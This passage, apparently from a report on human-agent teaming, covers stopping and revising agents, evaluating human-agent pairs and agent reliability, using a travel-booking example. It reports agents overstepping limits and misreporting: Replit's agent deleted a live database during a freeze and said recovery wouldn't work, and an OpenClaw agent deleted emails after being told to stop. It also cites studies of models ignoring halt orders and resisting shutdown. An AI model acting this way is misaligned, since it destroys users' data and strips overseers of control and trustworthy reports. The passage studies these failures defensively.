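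The proof assumes that the steps the agent keeps must form an unbroken run from the start. Suppose the agent bought Dana's ticket and then Lee's, only Lee is still coming, and the airline charges $100 to cancel either ticket. The algorithm would cancel both tickets and buy Lee's again, paying an extra $100 and perhaps a higher fare. If the agent had bought Lee's ticket first, the algorithm would have kept it. Checking each purchase separately and canceling only Dana's ticket would be cheaper.

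Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm on planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report, using simulated tools. They ran the agent 144 times for each way of responding to a change. The agent used DeepSeek-V3, and a separate copy of the same model scored the results.

| Response to the change | Quality, from 1 to 5 | Completed actions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knew about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
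| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Continue with the new instruction added | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

The Revision Absorber did about as well as starting again and discarded far less work. But each change arrived immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so there was almost no later work to discard. The main test therefore doesn't cover cases where a valid purchase follows a conflicting one. The algorithm also used more tokens, about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000 for starting again. Both counts include scoring.

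Cancellations are the closest match to Dana's withdrawal, and for those, starting again scored 3.46 and the Revision Absorber scored 2.94. Undoing the right action helps only if the model can then make a sensible new plan. With Claude Haiku 4.5 running the agent, the Revision Absorber averaged 2.07 across all kinds of change, no better than ignoring the change.

### Two agents that didn't stop

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents, including two that show what can happen when directability fails.

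In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told it not to change anything. It also told him that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). A user who relied on the agent's account would have given up on recoverable data.

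The freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its system for restoring data and add a planning-only mode. Separating the databases addresses the cause most directly, because it removes the agent's access to the live one.

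The second case involved OpenClaw, software for running a personal AI agent. A director of alignment at Meta, whose field is making AI systems do what people intend, watched an OpenClaw agent begin deleting emails from her inbox. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

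Wang and colleagues do not make clear whether the model received the commands and carried on, or whether the commands were still waiting in a queue. Better training might fix the first problem but not the second. A stop button on the phone would have worked in either case if it halted the program itself.

### A stop that doesn't depend on the model

A stop command sent as a message works only if the model acts on it. The harness can instead stop the agent by refusing to run any more of the model's actions. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compares the two methods.

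In one experiment, 40 agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received an order to halt while checking the health of a server, and none stopped. When the order appeared in the output of a command, no agent mentioned it. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, all 20 agents acknowledged it but finished the job anyway, running about 2.5 more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs of the same task, so the result depends heavily on the model.

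A later experiment used six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, on a simulated task:

| Kind of stop | Runs in which the agent stopped |
|---|---|
| The model had to obey the order | 28 of 120 |
| The harness ended the loop when the order appeared | 120 of 120 |

Munirathinam acknowledges that the second result is true by design, but it confirms that the mechanism worked with all six models. Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28 voluntary stops.

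Newer models don't necessarily obey instructions. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) told twelve models to wait and give up a higher payoff. Claude Opus 4.7 generally complied, but Claude Opus 4.6 resisted. A developer who upgrades a model therefore has to test this behavior again.

A more firmly worded instruction to allow shutdown may not make a model comply. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. The paper recommends controls on the conventional software around the model, such as revoking the model's credentials or cutting its connection.

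Even an enforced stop can't recall a payment that has already reached the airline or halt a program running outside the harness. It can also leave a job half finished, with a seat reserved but not paid for. For the travel agent, it would make sense to block new payments at once but still allow searches and status checks, so the model can help sort out any unfinished bookings.

### When Dana withdraws

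Dana's email arrives after the agent has bought two nonrefundable tickets at $650 each, one for Dana and one for Lee. When the manager presses pause, the harness blocks new payments and checks with the airline that no other purchase is under way. The manager then writes, "Dana isn't coming. Book for three."

The agent should go through the job item by item:

| Item | Still valid? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
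| Dana's ticket | No | Count the $650 as spent and ask the airline about a credit |
| Lee's ticket | Yes | Leave it alone |
| Two tickets not yet bought | Yes | Check the fares again and request approval |
| Plan for four rooms | Partly | Change it to three |
| Search results | Mostly | Reuse them, but update prices and the number of guests |
| $6,000 budget | Unknown | Ask the manager |

Suppose the manager replies that the budget is now $4,500, or $1,500 for each remaining traveler. Three people would have cost $3,930 from the start, but Dana's ticket brings the total to $4,580, which is $80 too much. The agent can't make up the difference by canceling anything, so it should show the manager the alternatives:

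| Option | Flights, including Dana's | Three rooms for three nights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original choices | $2,600 | $1,980 | $4,580 |
| Use $590 connecting flights for the last two travelers | $2,480 | $1,980 | $4,460 |
| Get a group rate of $200 a night by phone | $2,600 | $1,800 | $4,400 |

The manager chooses the group rate and takes over the hotel booking, since the agent can't make the call. Payments stay blocked in the meantime. Before handing the job back, the manager enters the hotel's confirmation number. The harness then marks the rooms as booked and shows the revised plan, now only two ticket purchases. If the manager pressed "Resume" without entering the number, the agent would find no rooms in its records and might book three more.

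## Judging how well the person and the agent work together

After Dana withdraws, the booking goes well only if the manager stops the purchases in time and the agent then books for three. Most agent benchmarks test neither a person's intervention nor the agent's response to it, because they measure how often an agent completes a task on its own.

### Why a solo success rate isn't enough

A solo success rate leaves out both the mistakes a person would fix and the good work a person would spoil. Let $s$ be the share of tasks the agent gets right alone. Let $r$ be the share of its failures that a person's involvement turns into successes, and $b$ the share of its successes that involvement turns into failures. The pair then succeeds at a rate of

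$$s(1-b) + (1-s)r$$

Comparing agents by their solo scores can lead a company to buy the one that works less well with a person. In an invented example, a manager checks the work of two travel-booking agents. The first books 90% of trips correctly, but its mistakes look plausible and the manager catches only one in ten. The second books 80% correctly, but its mistakes are easy to see and the manager catches three in four. If the manager never spoils a correct booking, 91% of trips end up right with the first agent and 95% with the second.

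The National Academies committee describes a similar surprise in medicine. An AI system detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists under controlled conditions, but it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of local conditions that were discovered only there. The committee also warns that people can perform worse with an AI system than without one. A fair test therefore includes people working without the AI.

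### What teaming researchers measure

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Use in agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Joint performance | Quality and completion time of the pair's work | Common, but seldom compared with the person alone |
| Workload | Ratings of effort and time pressure | Occasional; benchmarks count messages or turns instead |
| Situation awareness | Questions during the task about what is happening and what comes next | Rare, apart from quizzes about a plan or code |
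| Trust matched to reliability | Trust or acceptance when the machine is right, compared with when it is wrong | Some experiments with planted errors; many studies ask only about satisfaction |
| Recovery from failure | Time a person takes to regain control after the automation fails | Rare |

The committee also lists newer measures. One is to have people predict what the AI system will do, which tests its predictability directly. Another is to track who volunteers information. In one experiment, an AI teammate volunteered less information than a person would, and over time its human teammates volunteered less as well.

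Researchers haven't settled on common scales for many of these measures. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found that even satisfaction had no standard questionnaire. It also found little assessment of whether teams could adapt to new conditions, as Dana's withdrawal requires them to do.

### Benchmarks with a simulated user

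Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a simulated user. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early example. The agent and the user share a workspace, and either can act or send a message without waiting for a turn. In the travel-planning task, the simulated user knows things about the trip that the agent can learn only by communicating.

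The pairs produced better plans than agents working alone, but they often failed to finish within 30 steps. The researchers scored quality only for finished plans. Counting an unfinished plan as zero gives a less favorable result:

| Model | Plans finished alone | Plans finished with a user | Quality of finished plans, alone and with a user | Quality with unfinished plans as zero, alone and with a user |
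|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 74% | 0.59, 0.67 | 0.52, 0.49 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 85% | 0.62, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 94% | 0.58, 0.68 | 0.57, 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 71% | 0.65, 0.71 | 0.48, 0.50 |

By that measure, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly benefited from having a user. Shao and colleagues also had 99 people work with the GPT-4o agent. Every pair finished, and users preferred the joint travel plan to a solo agent's plan 86% of the time. But the solo agent received only the original request, so it could not learn preferences that emerged later.

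Those models are long out of date, but newer benchmarks have built on the method. In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 397 tasks, first alone and then in equal partnership with a simulated user. The success rate rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points. On 35 tasks with actions that needed authorization, the share of runs with an unauthorized action fell by 26.9 points. The weakest model gained almost nothing because it couldn't use the help.

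Wu and colleagues also report a "rescue rate", the share of solo failures that succeed with a user. This is $r$ in the formula above, and it can look good even when the pair does worse than the agent alone. GPT-4.1 solved five of 31 airline tasks alone and three with a user. The reported rates imply that two tasks it had failed alone succeeded with a user, while four it had solved alone failed. These are single runs on few tasks, so chance may explain much of the change.

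The same thing happened when the simulated user volunteered information at a fixed point. The number of research tasks solved rose from 20 to 21 out of 30, with eight new successes and seven new failures. A designer who saw only the average would not know to investigate those failures.

Other successors assess the agent's teamwork separately from its results. *RealCLI* (2026) gives agents that work through a computer's command line one score for task success and another for collaboration success. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes 94 tasks based on records of events such as aviation incidents and chemical accidents. Each task puts a model in a small team where one teammate is scripted to create a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or holding back a key fact. The script branches depending on the model's responses, but its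 lines are fixed, so different models face comparable pressure.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of customer in a customer-service benchmark. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, where a person would have objected. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers. The simulators also rated the agents too highly, and more capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

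An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only that model, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. The researchers also tested 18 of the tasks with people. The agent succeeded with 39% of American participants on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs, and with 31% on tasks it had never completed in simulation. Some of this difference between simulated and human results is probably chance, because the researchers had sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. An average across participants would also have hidden that the agent succeeded with 51% of speakers of Standard American English and 39% of speakers of African American Vernacular English.

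Researchers are trying to make user simulators more realistic. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), for instance, compares them with 483 recorded customer-service conversations. But a simulator that matches people in a short conversation still doesn't tire after 40 approval requests or worry about losing its own money.

In *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals using Claude on their own work, for 115 hours in total. The professionals used 66% of the agent's contributions unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. They rated their satisfaction at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 85% of sessions. Neither adoption nor satisfaction shows that the work was correct, since people also adopt mistakes they haven't noticed.

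Hayati and colleagues then asked models to predict those satisfaction ratings from the recordings. The predictions' correlation with the real ratings was 0.38 for GPT-6 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1 would be perfect. Developers therefore can't yet use a model's predictions in place of asking users how satisfied they were.

### A field experiment with 2,234 people

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or a GPT-4o agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to create ads for a think tank's annual report, using a shared editor and a chat window. The agent could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had, although 94.5% of those with an agent recognized it.

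A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of them on X, where they appeared 4.9 million times.

| Measure | People with an agent, compared with people with a human partner |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 24% higher |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of text work done by the partner | 58%, compared with 50% |
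| Ads per person | 50% more |
| Text quality, out of 7 | 0.32 higher |
| Image quality, out of 7 | 0.14 lower |
| Variety of the ad text | Lower |
| Click rate, cost per click and viewing time on X | No significant difference |

The 50% gain is per person, and two people together still produced more ads than one person with an agent. Nobody worked alone, so the gain may have come from the agent speeding people up or from human partners slowing each other down.

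Among people who worked with an agent, those whose messages stuck to the task produced ads that were rated higher. Ju and Aral conclude that communicating this way improves performance, but they randomized only who people worked with, not how they communicated. People who were better at the job may also have written more direct instructions.

The experiment gives strong evidence about joint output and communication. It didn't measure workload, situation awareness or recovery, and a single 40-minute session is too short to show whether people become complacent.

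### What 695 incidents add

Incident records cover the serious failures that a short experiment is unlikely to produce. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* uses these records and includes the Replit and OpenClaw cases. Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records in two public databases. They searched for agent products and related terms, removed duplicates and checked 950 candidates against the original reports. They excluded 255 because no agent was involved, nothing actually failed or the failure didn't arise from interaction with people.

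Two researchers described what went wrong in 200 of the remaining incidents, grouped the descriptions into failure modes and revised the definitions over more than 16 rounds. They then independently coded the same 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

Autonomy was coded as low if the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent worked alone between the points where the user was involved. An incident could have several failure modes.

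| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 |
| **Limited visibility** | **19** | **19** |
| **Insufficient control** | **45** | **36** |
| **Boundary violation** | **170** | **91** |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff fails | 25 | 17 |
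| No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Behavior drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Authority extends beyond its purpose | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

I compare percentages because there are more low-autonomy incidents than high-autonomy ones. Boundary violations, in which an agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated, appear in 38% of incidents in each group. Limited visibility appears in 4% of low-autonomy incidents and 8% of high-autonomy ones, and insufficient control appears in 10% and 15%, respectively. The groups differ most in failures that someone could see but had no time to stop, which appear in 1% of low-autonomy incidents and 22% of high-autonomy ones.

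These percentages describe published incidents, not the risk of using an agent. The databases overrepresent severe and newsworthy failures and omit sessions in which nothing went wrong. The search was also incomplete. Of 280 records it excluded, 23 qualified, which suggests that about 230 more remain among the 2,775 in that group.

Not all the systems are language-model agents. The incidents go back to 2016 and include a Tesla crash and a smart speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. Since most high-autonomy incidents are recent, some of the contrast between the columns may reflect newer products and different news coverage.

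### Where the evidence disagrees

Agents did worse with simulated users than with real people in Collaborative Gym, where real people made sure their plans got finished, while agents paired with simulated users ran out of steps. Agents did better with simulated users in the customer-service tests, where real people played a customer who depended on the agent to complete the job. Because the difference can go either way, a developer can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

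The findings on working in parallel also conflict. In a small follow-up by Shao and colleagues, 70% of the professionals preferred a version that let the person and the agent act at the same time over one with strict turns. Hayati and colleagues found slightly lower satisfaction in sessions where people did more while the agent was working. Difficult tasks might cause both the multitasking and the lower satisfaction, so the direct comparison by Shao and colleagues is better evidence about the design, though it covered only two kinds of task.

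A more important disagreement is over whether keeping a person involved prevents failures. Wang and colleagues argue that lowering autonomy changes how the agent fails, not whether it fails, because all 12 failure modes appear at both levels of autonomy. Their data can't establish that, because a failure mode could still be much rarer at one level. Wu and colleagues measured a reduction in unauthorized actions, but only with a simulated user.

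Delegation looks safer in the experiment than in the incident records partly because much less was at stake. A person had to submit every ad, and a poor ad did little harm, while an agent with a company credit card can do more damage.

### A test plan for the travel agent

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the model and the task the same while varying the controls. For the travel agent, one group of managers might approve every action and another might approve only purchases. A third group should book the trip without an agent. The agent should also book the trip alone several times, because its results can differ between runs.

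Simulated users are good enough for early tests, such as finding out whether the agent ignores "Book for three". The final tests need real office managers, with simulated payments and a bonus that shrinks when they waste money. Software can introduce each failure at a set point so that everyone faces the same problem:

| Planted failure | What to record | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
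| Dana withdraws after the agent has bought two tickets | Time until the manager pauses the agent, and until the plan is right for three | The pair buys anything else for Dana |
| The agent reports free cancellation, but the hotel's confirmation says otherwise | Whether the manager checks, and how confident they are | Managers accept the false report about as often as a true one |
| The agent tries to add a $25 seat upgrade that nobody requested | Whether an approval request appears, and the manager's answer | The agent buys it without approval |
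| The agent tries to pay after the manager presses pause | Any new payment | Even one payment starts |
| The manager knows about the $200 room limit, but the agent doesn't | Whether either mentions it before booking | Pairs break the limit more often than managers working alone |

Some trips should have no planted failure. Otherwise, a manager who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

The evaluator should pause the test at two unannounced points and ask the manager who has a ticket, how much money is left and what the agent will do next. The answers measure the manager's situation awareness and the agent's predictability. The manager can rate their workload at the end.

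The overall result should add the money wasted to the cost of the manager's time, at the $40 an hour used earlier. Suppose managers working alone take three hours and waste $30 on average, for a total cost of $150. With the agent they take 45 minutes but waste $130, for a total of $160. The agent has made the result $10 worse, even though it saved more than two hours and the managers may have enjoyed using it.

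Sixty managers would be enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If all 60 responded correctly to Dana's withdrawal, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, since $0.95^{60}$ is roughly 0.05. Testing the pause button doesn't require a human participant, so software can do it thousands of times.

The same managers should return for several weeks, with planted failures in only some of the sessions. If the managers catch fewer mistakes by the end, the design has failed, even if the average over the weeks looks good.

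## Where teaming frameworks fail to fit open-ended, unpredictable agents

The test plan for the travel agent has the same managers return for several weeks. If the developer switches to a new model in the third week, the managers will no longer know how the agent tends to behave, even though its name and screen look the same. The teaming frameworks of the 2010s mostly assumed that a machine would stay the same unless someone deliberately changed it and told the operators.

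Teaming frameworks also assumed that people knew which actions the machine could take, that its operators were trained, that its display showed its true state, and that people would understand the machine better the longer they worked with it.

### Testing the assumptions

A language-model agent can do whatever its tools allow, unlike NASA's diversion planner. If it can only search for, hold and buy flights, its list of actions is short, though it can still enter the wrong date. If it has a web browser, it can fill in any form it finds, and if it can run code, it can do almost anything the computer permits. The assumption of a known set of actions therefore fails for general-purpose agents but can hold for an agent with a few narrow tools.

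People who use language-model agents usually aren't trained operators. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee describe the model behind much of the older research as supervisory control, in which an operator oversees a capable machine in a well-defined task and designers improve the result by supplying the right information at the right time. They think poorly defined work requires more than this. They would also assess a machine's "responsivity", its ability to anticipate what a person needs and respond usefully in varied situations. A responsive AI travel agent would mention that it can't phone the hotel when a call would save money, instead of leaving that limitation to its terms of use. This would suit an untrained office manager, but Chiou and Lee were still developing their criteria and had not yet tested them with users.

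A display can show the agent's true state if it uses confirmations and the harness's log, but not if it relies on the model's own account.

Experimental evidence supports the assumption of a stable machine. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), people worked with an AI classifier that made mistakes on a particular kind of item, such as blue squares, and gradually learned where it went wrong. When the researchers updated the classifier without adding new kinds of mistake, the team did better. When an update made it more accurate overall but wrong about different items, the team did worse than with no update, because people had to learn the pattern again. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, found that tailoring updates to individual users could reduce this trade-off, moderately on average and a great deal for some people.

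A language-model agent can change in more ways than that classifier can. Its developer may replace the model, rewrite the agent's standing instructions, give it a new tool or let it remember past jobs. The developer can keep an old model running, but then users miss the improvements in the new one.

### Why working together may not help

The remaining assumption, that repeated work improves understanding, is the main target of Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty about an agent:

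| Uncertainty about | When it arises | In the travel booking |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's course of action | During a job | It may choose a hotel first and then find that no flight arrives before check-in closes |
| The standing of its outputs | Whenever it produces something | "This is the cheapest refundable fare" reads the same whether it compared forty fares or four |
| Whether it is still the same system | Between jobs | After an update, it favors cheap flights over short ones |

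Lou and colleagues start from team situation awareness, the idea that team members can coordinate when they understand their situation similarly enough. They think this still describes what a person and an agent must share, but the person now has to notice more than the agent's latest result. For example, choosing a hotel early limits which flights will work, so the person needs to recognize that choice as a commitment.

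The two also need what Lou and colleagues call "projection congruence", meaning they expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. For example, the manager might pay $60 to avoid a connection when the agent wouldn't, and checking that they agree on every fare and room rate wouldn't reveal this difference.

In the older theory, people close such gaps by working together. They compare what they expected with what happened, correct each other and gradually converge. Lou and colleagues give several reasons why this may fail with an agent:

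- The agent can revise its plan faster than a person can follow, so the person corrects a version that no longer exists.
- A plausible early result can anchor the person's thinking and discourage them from looking at alternatives.
- The agent learns from responses that its own earlier output has shaped.
- An update can make an accurate lesson about the agent obsolete.

The third reason is that an agent can mistake the effects of its own filtering for the manager's preferences. Suppose the agent shows the manager only direct flights, the manager picks one, and the agent records that the manager prefers direct flights. The next year, its records seem to give it more reason to hide connecting flights. Each time this happens, the agent becomes more confident in a preference that the manager never expressed.

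Lou and colleagues also warn that people may think they control an agent because they agree with its results. If this year's itinerary looks as sensible as last year's, the manager has no reason to suspect that the agent has started weighing price and convenience differently. They therefore want people to renew an agent's authority at set points, such as before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or passes work to an outside system.

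This conceptual paper reports no new data, and most of its claims concern what may happen. The evidence it cites for anchoring comes from people who received advice from algorithms, which is simpler than supervising an agent. It also overstates the contrast with older machines in places, since the meeting assistants in California were already learning from their users' choices around 2001. The three kinds of uncertainty are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. A plan preview helps with the first, independent records help with the second, and only a notice of what has changed helps with the third.

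### What data would test the argument

In the 2019 experiment, an update disrupted people's understanding of the machine, which supports Lou and colleagues. But people's performance then settled again, which counts against them and is what the older theory would predict. Supporting the stronger claim would require evidence that people and agents fail to converge even with time, or that they converge on something wrong.

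A suitable study would have managers book twenty trips each over several weeks. One group would use the same version of the agent throughout, another would get a new model halfway through, and a third would use an agent that remembers their choices. Before each purchase, the manager would predict what the agent would buy and say how confident they were. The manager and the agent would separately rank price, travel time and flexibility, to measure how far their priorities agreed.

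The researchers would need to run each request several times without the manager. If an agent picks a direct flight in six runs out of ten, nobody can expect to predict its choice more than 60% of the time, however well they know the agent. Without knowing this limit, the researchers could mistake the agent's randomness for the manager's failure to learn.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
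| Predictions approach the ceiling in every group | Repeated work still improves understanding |
| Predictions get worse after the update, then recover | Updates are costly, but the older theory survives |
| Confidence rises while predictions stay poor | Working together produces false agreement, as Lou and colleagues fear |
| Priorities match only in the group with memory, and managers there see fewer alternatives | The agent may have shaped the preferences it learned |

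### How much agents vary between runs

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the variation between runs, which is the main factor in the ceiling. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, giving each model five attempts at every task. The tasks came from GAIA, the benchmark of open-ended questions used to test Magentic-UI, and from τ-bench, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers.

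They scored how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task as

$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, which is why the score means little without the success rate beside it.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, which also covered robustness and how well an agent's confidence matched its results, improved only slightly. Most of that improvement came on the airline tasks. Princeton's *Agent* profile of GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways.

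Some of this variation persisted even when the researchers set the software to choose the most likely text each time, a setting that reasoning models didn't offer. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how busy a server is, are enough to change the course of a run. Developers therefore can't rely on that setting to make an agent behave the same way every time.

Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) found more stable sequences in 1,140 runs of six older models, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1 in the order of tools. But those tasks typically took only two or three tool calls, which leaves little room for the order to change. The agents' inputs to the tools varied more, with a similarity of 0.69.

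Yagubyan calls that second kind of variation benign because it didn't predict failure, whereas agents that changed their sequence of tools failed more often. That is reassuring for search terms and the wording of emails, but less so for a ticket, where the agent enters the traveler's name, the date and the fare type, and one wrong entry can waste $650.

Variation between runs can also signal that an answer may be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions. Depending on the model, agents followed an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. They answered 82% to 87% correctly when they followed at most two sequences, compared with 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. The travel agent could plan the trip three times and consult the manager if the itineraries differed. However, three matching itineraries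 could still share a mistake, and the agent can't test a purchase this way because each run would buy something.

Mehta also found that testing each model only once would rank models in the wrong order 29% of the time, so a company that chose between two agents this way could pick the worse one.

These studies mostly measure the agent by itself. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that evaluators of systems that act or keep memories should also ask whether people can recover from a failure and keep the system under control, both of which are teaming questions.

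### Right once and right every time

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, and each run is independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

If an agent books 90% of trips correctly, an office that books eight trips a year would more likely than not have at least one go wrong. But two very different agents can have that same success rate. One hypothetical agent always fails on trips that involve two airlines, which make up a tenth of all trips, and never fails otherwise, while another has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any trip.

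| | Fails on the same tenth of trips | Can fail on any trip |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one run of a randomly chosen trip | 90% | 90% |
| Consistency score, $C$ | 1 | 0.64 |
| Eight successes on the same trip, averaged over all trips | 90% | 43% |
| Eight successes on eight different trips | 43% | 43% |
| The same, once the manager has learned to book two-airline trips by hand | 100% | 43% |

An agent that fails in a regular pattern and one that fails at random can cause equal trouble at first, but a manager who works with them can learn the first agent's pattern. A shared mental model can therefore make up for an agent's regular weaknesses, but it helps much less with random failures.

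Even on simple questions, a model that succeeds once does not always succeed again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and under the strict score a model passes a family only if it gets all four right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

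The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their strict scores averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top result, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best performance and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The larger gaps matter to developers who run agents on small, cheap models.

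The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more for an agent that reads screenshots of a booking site than for one that receives fares as text. The test used single questions without tools, so its scores don't directly measure performance on a job with forty actions, where a small mistake can carry forward or the agent can notice and fix it.

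### Four replies

Human teammates also vary in how they do a task, such as the order in which they book a trip, and they make odd mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday problem could cause both people and models to make errors. Both could correctly answer that soup would get warmer in one setting, but did poorly when the changed word meant the soup was left on the table to cool. People who had missed a question once were much more likely to miss it again, so many of their errors were regular, like those of the first agent in the table.

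This reply shows that teamwork doesn't require identical steps, but it is weaker on whether the agent is still the same system. A colleague who changes how they work will usually say so, and a replacement is visibly a different person. The manager would know if someone new had taken over the bookings, but may never be told that the agent is running on a new model. Lou and colleagues add that shared norms and accountability restrain people in ways that don't apply to an agent.

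A second reply is that language makes renegotiating easy. The operator of a 2010s planning system could choose only from the options on its screen, while the manager can type "Price matters more than time this year" and carry on. Clear wording does help. In Yagubyan's study, the similarity of what agents entered into their tools was 0.72 for well-specified tasks and 0.52 for ambiguous ones, a larger effect than the choice of model.

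Language makes it easy for a manager to ask an agent for a change, but the manager still has to check that the agent made it. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models succeeded less often when the same request was reworded, so the manager can't be sure that a clear instruction will have the same effect next time. Agents have also acknowledged a change and then kept to the old request. The manager should preferably check early, since 60% of the differences between Yagubyan's runs began within the first two steps.

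The most useful reply is that software can limit the agent to a bounded set of actions again. If the harness checks each purchase against the approved plan before payment, the agent may take a different route to the purchase every time, but it can't buy a fifth ticket. The manager doesn't need to predict each step because they know the worst outcome any sequence of steps can produce.

The evidence for this is indirect. Yagubyan's agents had ten fixed tools and behaved fairly consistently. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, reports moderate gains on highly structured tasks and barely any on open-ended ones. Neither study compared the same task with and without limits, and structured tasks may be easier. Limits also make agents less flexible. An agent confined to one booking site can't find a room elsewhere when that site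 has none. And a limit on payments doesn't stop an agent from giving a misleading explanation. Still, the reply works for high-stakes actions that a developer can describe in advance.

The last reply is that better models fail less, which is true and important. An agent needs a success rate of about 98.7% per run to have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, and that is achievable on some tasks. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that agents are still far from perfect on realistic work. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, but they had not clearly improved at predicting which tasks they would fail. Wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation on the airline tasks.

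Better models also make one of the five assumptions harder to satisfy. For an office with eight trips a year, an agent that succeeds on 99% of trips would fail about once every twelve years. The manager would have almost no failures to learn from and little reason to keep checking. For a nonrefundable purchase, it makes sense to rely less on the manager's experience with the agent and more on a check that works the first time it is needed.

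### Which ideas transfer

The results favor ideas that limit or reveal what an agent does over those that depend on foreseeing its steps.

| Teaming idea | Does it transfer? | What a designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Directability | Yes | Give the user a stop that the harness enforces |
| The operator's authority over who does what | Yes | Let the user set limits and change them during the work |
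| Observability of the current state | Yes | Take the state from logs and confirmations |
| Transparency about reasons and forecasts | With changes | Label the model's own account, and calculate forecasts with ordinary software where possible |
| Common ground | With changes | Confirm the priorities behind a choice, and confirm them again on the next job |
| Plays and working agreements | With changes | Have software enforce the important terms, since a model may interpret the same sentence differently |
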